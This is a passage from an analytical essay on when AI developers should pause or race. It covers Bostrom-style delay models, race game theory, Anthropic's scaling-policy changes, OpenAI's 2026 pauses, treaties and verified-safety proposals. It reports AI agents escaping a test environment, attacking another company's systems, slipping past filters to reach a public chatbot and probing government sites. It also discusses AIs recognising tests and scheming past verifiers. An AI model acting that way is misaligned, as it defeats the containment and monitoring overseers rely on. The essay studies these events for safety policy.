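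Another reader of Bostrom's model calculated how much longer people could wait if they gave up some of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the model gives a wait of 8 months and a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people gave up a tenth of that, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The short wait therefore depends on people caring almost entirely about those now living.

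The same reader attacked the 97% threshold by imagining a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this plan monstrous, but the simple model gives it the same value as a 97% chance that everybody dies. That gamble is arguably worse than the plan, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the threshold only marks when life expectancy goes up, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He also said there may be a moral difference between deliberately killing people chosen by lottery and letting technology advance. His reply is a fair defence of the simple model, but under the later models, launching at a risk of around 20% is sometimes the best choice, so the objection still applies to them with smaller numbers.

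In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon normally needs a patient's agreement before a dangerous operation, and Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in return for a thousand-year life. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's calculations could inform but not replace.

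Medical progress could lengthen the best pause even if people's values stayed the same. If the death rate before the launch also fell to 1 in 1,400 a year once AGI arrived, the best pause in Bostrom's first scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50%. It would be about 15 years for people who cared more about the distant future. One reader criticised Bostrom for showing how much this possibility matters without estimating how likely it is.

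Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who could ever live and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If humanity could use the resources of space for a billion years, a year's delay would waste only a billionth of the possible future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to ten million years.

Launching eventually can still be the best choice. A loss of one billionth a year acts like a very small hazard in Binder's formula. If research cut the launch risk at a rate of 20% a year and there were no other dangers, the best time to launch would be after about 88 years, when the risk would be about five in a billion. If the rate were 2%, the wait would be about 760 years. Adding a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year to the 20% case shortens the wait to about 18 years. Once future people count, the loss from waiting depends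 mainly on how likely humanity is to destroy itself in the meantime.

### Adding a rival

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new laws and ends when a competitor catches up, so it can't easily become permanent. But he says the leader is only a few months ahead, which is too short for the 1.3-year pause in his scenario.

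A rival can be added to Binder's model as another hazard. Suppose that the rival launches at a hazard rate λ, and that the rival's AI has a fixed probability *q* of killing everyone. The first developer's risk *R* still falls at a rate *g*. To keep the sum simple, ignore all other dangers and suppose that the developer cares only about avoiding catastrophe. If it plans to launch after *t* years, the chance of a good outcome is

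(1 − *q*) + exp(−λ*t*) × (*q* − *R*).

The first part is the chance of success if the rival goes first. The developer improves on it by *q* − *R* if it launches before the rival does, which has a probability of exp(−λ*t*). Waiting makes the developer's own AI safer at a rate of *gR*, but it brings a chance λ per year of losing the advantage *q* − *R*. The best launch comes when these are equal:

*gR* = λ(*q* − *R*), which gives *R* = λ*q*/(λ + *g*).

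Let *g* be 0.2 and let both risks start at 0.4. A fast rival with λ at 0.3 has about a 26% chance of launching in any given year, and a slow rival with λ at 0.05 has about a 5% chance. The chances of a good outcome are:

| Developer's plan | Against the fast rival | Against the slow rival |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 60% | 60% |
| Launch at the best time | 67% (after 2.6 years, at 24% risk) | 81% (after 8 years, at 8% risk) |
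| Hold out for a 0.1% risk (30 years) | 60% | 69% |
| Never launch | 60% | 60% |

Against the fast rival, the developer who holds out has only about one chance in 8,000 of launching first, so holding out is almost the same as never launching. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured λ, *q* or *g* for a superintelligence, but they show that rivalry can matter more than background dangers. The fast rival adds a danger of λ*q*, or 12% a year, so including Binder's background hazard of 1% would raise the best launch risk only from 24% to about 25.5%.

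The threshold in the formula never rises above *q*, however fast the rival is. A developer that wants only to avoid catastrophe should therefore never launch an AI more dangerous than the rival's, even if the rival will launch anyway. It should usually wait until its own AI is considerably safer.

Misjudging the rival can therefore lower the chance of a good outcome. Suppose the developer believes the rival's risk, *q*, is 0.4 and plans to launch at 24% risk, but *q* is really 0.2. The chance of a good outcome is then 78%, against 80% if the developer had left the launch to the rival. Karnofsky's warning that developers easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer applies here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to deploy AGI, describes three cases in which a competitor speeds up because it believes it is better at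 safety.

The rival's risk might also fall over time. If it started at the same level as the developer's and fell equally fast, the developer would gain nothing by launching first, and every year without a launch would make the eventual launch safer. Sharing safety research with a rival therefore weakens the argument for beating them, as long as it doesn't also help them launch sooner.

Developers may also value winning for its own sake. If the developer regards the rival's success as only half as good as its own, the developer's best threshold in the example with the fast rival rises from 24% to 42%. Since its risk starts at 40%, it launches at once, and it would do so even if its AI were slightly more dangerous than the rival's.

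### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation as a race in which every team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

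Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. Against this, it has a 1/*n* chance of winning with a more dangerous AI. Neither raising nor lowering safety helps a team when

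*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a greater role for skill makes it safer.

Armstrong and colleagues then let teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
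|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability gives up safety if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win, which limits the damage. If everyone's capabilities are public, even a very strong leader will cut safety when the second team is close behind. The leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team tied for first takes no precautions.

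A race in which every team's capabilities are public is usually more dangerous than one in which each team knows only its own, but it can be safer if skill matters little and enmity is low. A race in which teams don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than either. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or merging projects, and merging would also reduce the number of teams.

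An important limit of their model is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down after seeing a rival do so. The model therefore leaves out any way for information to help teams keep an agreement, though it includes the way information can increase the temptation to cut corners.

### When one developer's haste speeds up the others

The formula for launching against a rival has a similar limit, because it treats λ as fixed. A rival may speed up or slow down when it sees the developer do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this to argue against the view that racing is always in a country's interest. If racing makes an opponent more likely to race, it gives the country a smaller advantage and makes the race more dangerous.

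Suppose the fast rival might become the slow one if the developer commits to waiting until its risk is 8%, which takes about 8 years. The chance of a good outcome is 81% if the rival slows down and about 63% if it doesn't. Launching at 24% risk gives a 67% chance, so committing to wait is better if the rival has more than about a one in four chance of slowing down. A developer that could watch the rival and change its plan would need even less confidence to try waiting.

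Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to each other this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Players made more unsafe choices when they fell behind or saw an opponent take risks, and those who began unsafely tended to continue. This suggests that early caution could be valuable, but players in a short game have much less at stake than companies or governments. The result about falling behind also means that a developer trying to gain a safe lead could provoke its rivals.

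*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and either firm can stop permanently. Once one firm has stopped, the other should continue only while another moment of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that moment.

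Suppose the two firms are rational, know this about each other, and see at once when the other stops. Then neither will go beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival had kept level and also stopped. Either can stop there, knowing the other will see it and stop too. That point may not be safe for everyone else, because the firms count only their own profits, and if those profits grow quickly enough, they may never want to stop.

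If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will keep racing whatever happens. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can do harm when trust is moderate. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

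*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the risk of disaster is low, each firm's best response is to race. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. At high levels, racing is no longer stable but keeping pace is. Firms that believe AI is very dangerous may therefore find it easier to hold back than firms that think the danger is moderate.

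In this model, keeping pace means that a firm that is behind races until it catches up, even if the leader has already paused. The leader pauses once it has gone as far beyond the safety research as it wants to, so the two can hold back together only if the leader is willing to lose its lead. Secrecy makes this harder, because a firm that hides its best systems can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

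## Waiting alone and waiting together

A developer that waits alone may lose its lead, but if all developers wait, the main downside is that the benefits of AI arrive later. Waiting together also reduces the risk of catastrophe more than one developer waiting alone. Suppose that three developers would each deploy an AI with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 27%. If one developer waits until its own risk is down to 2%, the total falls only to about 21%. If all three wait until their risks are each down to 2%, it falls to about 6%.

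In an essay on restraint in AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, describes two ways a developer can wait alone. It can burn a lead, which means using its head start for safety work and moving again before anyone overtakes it. Or it can drop out of the race, which means slowing down or stopping even though it will fall behind. A developer can burn only the lead it has, which may be very small if everyone else is racing too. Dropping out leaves the other developers as dangerous as before, although the one that drops out can still do safety research and share the results.

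### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic once seemed to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals were doing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the original September 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

The company withdrew this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

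The new policy separates Anthropic's unconditional plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate most AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither outsiders, nor the developer's own staff, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, records of all its critical development work, and regular tests of how its models behave. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

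Anthropic kept a commitment to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic therefore still promises to give up a lead for safety, but no longer promises to leave the race. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when pausing alone would weaken Anthropic's position most and when caution might be most needed. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

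For everything else, the company now relies on public disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the dangers that other developers' models pose anyway, it must compare its precautions with theirs, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report. One roadmap goal was to develop an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that the roadmap gets work done, but Anthropic chose the goal partly because it looked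 achievable, and meeting it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations that its commitments don't cover. Under the policy's more precise definition, a model is highly capable if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

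### Whether the promise was worth keeping

Karnofsky helped to devise policies of this kind in 2023 and later worked on the replacement for Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He regrets that so many people came to think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

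Karnofsky's main objection to the old policy is that Anthropic would soon have been unable to meet its requirements. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would be capable enough to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. He also thought the rule distorted judgement, because staff would constantly have to argue either that a model fell below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough.

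Karnofsky supports rules that developers can meet with effort. Anthropic's old policy required it to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks this pushed many busy teams into work they would otherwise have neglected. But Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused when it first became worried would therefore pause long before it could persuade anyone else. Karnofsky expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, such a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause might be right in other circumstances, but he doesn't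 trust anyone to define them in advance.

Oliver Habryka, who had criticised Bostrom's timing model, was one of the sharpest critics of the change in the online discussion. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had encouraged him to hold the company to account. In his view, a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the condition for a pause once that condition is met. He argued that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

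Other participants objected to dividing developers into cautious and incautious ones. One argued that a cautious company is no longer cautious if it responds to a reckless one by moving as fast as it can. Another criticized Anthropic for treating the lack of political support for a pause as fixed, arguing that the company could do a great deal to create that support by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

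In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's decision to drop its commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

Karnofsky is probably right that a promise to pause for years would not have been kept, and if so, it was more honest to withdraw it early than at the last moment. But Habryka's complaint is about more than one company's conduct, because developers can wait together only if they believe one another's promises. A promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep gives a rival little reason to slow down in return.

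### Developers that did wait

Within months of Anthropic's change, its main competitor, OpenAI, stopped some of its work twice. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

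OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the expense is permanent, because monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. Staff who receive an alert now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, or they must pause the work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The second pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filters around its test environment and contacted a public chatbot. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more alignment work, but ChatGPT kept running. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after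 agents probed US government sites* that the company said it expected to pause again and would resume only when it was confident that it had "additional safeguards". Training restarted on 1 October.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

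On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next leading model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. He might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

| What the developer held back | Length of the wait | Known cost |
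|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models, summer 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Research delays and more computing power for monitoring |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | One abandoned training run |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, but a successor followed in November | A product launch some weeks late |
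| Anthropic: release of its next leading model | At least six weeks from 30 November | Not yet known |

Rivals gained little from Anthropic's delay that outsiders can see. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI ability, OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra kept the highest score, 169, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and scored 174. That five-point gap represents about four months of progress at the recent rate. But by 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay.

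These cases are evidence against the idea that pausing alone always means losing the race, but these pauses lasted weeks, and Karnofsky was worried about pauses lasting years. OpenAI also wasn't entirely alone, because Anthropic had paused inessential training after security failures of its own and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability. The index covers only public models, so it would miss any gains a rival made in secret.

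What a developer holds back also matters. A developer that delays a release loses sales, but its researchers can keep working on the model and its successors, so it may lose none of its technical lead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes Anthropic's delay as a pause on general release. OpenAI's pauses in training came closer to giving up a technical lead. But a pause in release does not address dangers that arise inside the company, where both of OpenAI's failures began.

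### Matching the safety work to the lead

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from how much time is likely to be available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes four situations that differ in who is willing to act.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
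| B | The US government, which helps American companies to stay ahead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | Perhaps 10 to 30 worried employees at a company that is mostly racing | Almost none |

The available time limits what is worth trying. With ten years, researchers could explore new ways of building AI and require strong evidence of safety at every step. A company with a six-month lead has to improve its existing methods, probably with AI doing much of the research. A few employees who can't delay anything need precautions that take so few resources that their managers won't object, such as better monitoring. Greenblatt imagines these employees getting about 3% of the company's computing power for safety work.

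Anthropic's promise to use a significant lead fits Plan C. OpenAI's pauses, at about two weeks each, fall between C and D. A developer that holds out for proof is acting as if it had the time Plan A allows, or perhaps even more. If it turns out to be in Plan D, it will have neither the proof nor the less demanding precautions it could have prepared.

This is a reason to prepare for several plans at once. Some advocates of a ban would give up alignment research and put all their effort into stopping AI development. Carlsmith thinks this makes sense only for someone who is very confident that humanity needs a ban lasting decades to survive. Good alignment research would help under any of Greenblatt's plans, while a campaign for a treaty mostly helps if it succeeds. But the situations these plans address are not equally good. Even if a developer in Plan D uses its two weeks as well as it can,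 as it should, its employees should still wish they were in Plan A.

### Why rivals might agree to wait

The case for restraint starts with the possibility that alignment will take longer than a race allows. Carlsmith says that people who accept this possibility but still reject restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if survival requires slowing down. He thinks they can do better, because the incentives to race may be weaker than they look.

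He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. One of them thinks that there is a 50% chance of extinction if it gets there first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. Suppose that both countries reason in this way, each believing that it is the safer one. Suppose also that a country values a future under its own leadership at 1, a future under its rival's at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. The expected values for either country are then:

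| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does better by matching its rival's choice to wait or rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect to be deserted. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a country should wait if it thinks the chance of its rival waiting is above about 46%. Evidence about the rival's behaviour can therefore change the decision, and so can repeated claims that the rival is bound to cheat.

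The cooperative outcome disappears if the hatred between the countries is strong enough. A country that valued its rival's leadership at less than about a ninth of its own would rush even if it knew the rival would wait. The cooperative outcome also disappears if one side doesn't believe in the danger. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. He believes fears about AI are overblown, so he may see nothing to gain from both countries waiting.

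Companies within one country have an easier problem, because a government can make them all wait. Carlsmith suggests that a company whose AI might kill everyone should have to produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or airliners. It would be illegal to go ahead until a neutral body had certified that the system met clear standards. Such a law would go far beyond the voluntary pause that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating with rival companies in September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

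### Treaties and thresholds

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt and propose a treaty that would put all powerful AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest a low limit on how many chips anyone could keep unmonitored, equivalent to eight of the best chips of 2024. Countries would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if its owners refused to close it. To people who think this is too much to ask, they point out that in the Second World War the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars to meet a threat smaller than extinction.

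Chips are promising to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow down in a pause, since there would be fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. It might also speed up if AI did the research.

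A government can watch for data centres from outside, but it can't easily tell whether another country's scientists are working on better algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective system of inspection. Carlsmith therefore thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, but is much more doubtful about decades. The low limit that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would gain more time, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips.

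In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety, as well as public support. This test does not require a proof of safety, but meeting it might take almost as long as finding one. Researchers who now disagree about whether alignment methods work could still disagree decades from now, and nobody has said how many dissenters would be enough to keep the ban in place.

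Carlsmith objects to tests of this kind if they ignore what another year of waiting would achieve. He puts the annual risk of existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%, and the average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75%. He thinks a well-run pause is worth continuing as long as each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, with the exact minimum depending on how much weight future generations get. He expects research to reduce the risk that quickly for at least several years. After that, the easy improvements might run out while scientists still disagree.

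He would prefer a series of limits to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, and the standard could change if an outlaw project began to catch up. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something similar on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its delay. According to The Next Web, they want companies to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise it only when developers have shown that their safeguards are adequate. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

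They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan objects to the yardstick, not to having limits, so the two companies may be closer to an agreement than they appear. But they don't know how to measure such a limit, so neither can check that the other is keeping to it.

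*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, proposes principles for legislation. Amodei argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold those models back, so the risk isn't fixed. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

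### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint, but he thinks some of them could leave the world worse off. He worries most that they would concentrate power. A national regulator doesn't have to own what it regulates. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft built by competing manufacturers. This arrangement is much harder to copy between hostile countries. If American developers wanted permission for a more powerful system, inspectors would have to see how it worked. The US government would assume that anything a Chinese inspector saw would soon reach Beijing, where it might help a secret project.

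The two obvious ways around this are both worrying. Countries could share all their secrets and merge their work into one international project, which would control the most powerful technology in the world. Or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everybody else, perhaps by using AI to achieve military dominance. Finding secret research on algorithms might also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

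Designers of a treaty can reduce these dangers by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and making their powers expire unless the members renew them. An unrestrained race may also concentrate power, since the winner could be a single company or government. A slower pace would give societies more time to build checks on whoever controls AI. These are good answers for a pause of a few years, but they work less well for one that lasts decades, because powers that need renewal may lapse before the pause ends, and people fear permanent ones.

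The other danger is that democracies will give up a lead to authoritarian governments. They might regulate their own companies while rivals carry on, or agree to a pause that gives those rivals time to catch up. In the worst case, an authoritarian state could use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith criticises people in AI safety who dismiss this risk because extinction would be worse or because they doubt that anybody could control a superintelligence. He thinks neither reason justifies ignoring it. The same worry carries considerable political weight, as Trump showed when he explained his refusal to slow down by saying that America was "leading China by a lot".

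One answer is to freeze every country at its current level, so that the leader stays ahead. Only the leader would consider this fair, and it would have to keep its methods secret from the inspectors. Another is for the leader to slow down only as far as its lead allows, which preserves its position but may not allow enough time. Amodei suggested in 2024 that democracies should first secure a clear advantage, partly by restricting their rivals' access to chips, and then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted their rules. That would protect democracies from falling behind, but it would concentrate power further, and a rival that believed it was losing permanently might start a war. Carlsmith gives no general rule for choosing between these dangers, and his arguments would not justify one, because the right choice depends on how likely misalignment is and who is ahead.

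Bostrom warned that pausing too early may discredit later pauses. Karnofsky adds that a leader can propose a general slowdown more credibly than a company that has fallen behind. On this view, a developer that drops out early gives up some of its power to bring about the agreement it wants. But a developer can also use this argument to justify racing for as long as it likes, so the argument is more convincing from one that has said publicly what agreement it would accept.

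Even a pause that avoids all these problems only provides time, and its supporters disagree about how to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares think present-day humans are not clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the techniques, wait for the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the work at the speed of a human brain. He would let AI systems do much of the alignment research under supervision, which is faster but means running fairly capable AIs during the pause. If he is right that a treaty will hold for only a few years, it will break down before the slower plan is finished.

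## Whether provable safety can arrive in time

A pause of a few years would be long enough to wait for a proof of safety only if researchers could produce one in that time. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe what researchers would have to produce. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. They argue that developers of dangerous AI should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They don't think tests alone can provide that guarantee, partly because an AI may recognise a test and behave differently.

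The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm rather than certainty, and they want the public to help decide how much risk is tolerable. In principle this is a good-enough standard, though far stricter than developers can meet today.

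The verifier can work as a gatekeeper between the AI and the world, without looking inside the AI. For example, an AI might propose a plan for running a power grid, with a proof that the plan keeps the voltage within set limits. The gatekeeper would let the plan through only if the proof was valid. Lying about a bad plan would not get it approved, so a scheming AI would have to find a bad plan that met the specification.

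### A valid proof about the wrong thing

Suppose engineers write software for a hospital pump that gives a patient a dose of painkiller every hour. In their world model, the body clears half the drug between doses. Their specification requires that the level in the blood never rise above 10 units. If each dose adds 5 units, the proof is short. A patient whose level is 10 or less will have 5 or less an hour later, and the next dose will bring it back to 10 at most. The patient starts at zero, so the level never goes above 10.

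This proof is valid, and a computer would accept it, but it assumes that the body clears half of the drug each hour. It doesn't apply to a patient whose failing kidneys clear only a fifth. After her first three doses her level would be 5, then 9, then 12.2, and it would keep rising towards 25.

In the next bed, the world model is accurate and the patient's level stays below 10. But he has also taken a sleeping pill, and with the pill a level of 8 is enough to stop his breathing. The pump meets its specification, but the engineers forgot to include that the safe level depends on what else the patient has taken.

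They could correct the first mistake with a more cautious model, by requiring the proof to hold for every patient who clears at least a fifth of the drug. Each dose could then add no more than 2 units, and a healthy patient's level would settle at about 4, which might do little for the pain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly. A world model can describe a range of things people might do instead of predicting what each person will do, and the verifier must then show that the AI is safe in every case. But a wider range forces the AI to be more cautious, and the range would be enormous for an AI that talks to millions of people.

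A guarantee can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step of a plan has a one in 10,000 chance of a safety failure, the chance of completing the plan without one is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. They also suggest monitoring the AI in use and handing control to a simpler backup system if events stop matching the model used for verification.

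Some critics may think the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to take over the world would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate model should be too. This shows at most that an AI could have such a model. People would still have to check it, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the most accurate models may be the hardest to understand. They also argue, more convincingly, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators can challenge them.

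### Theory first at MIRI

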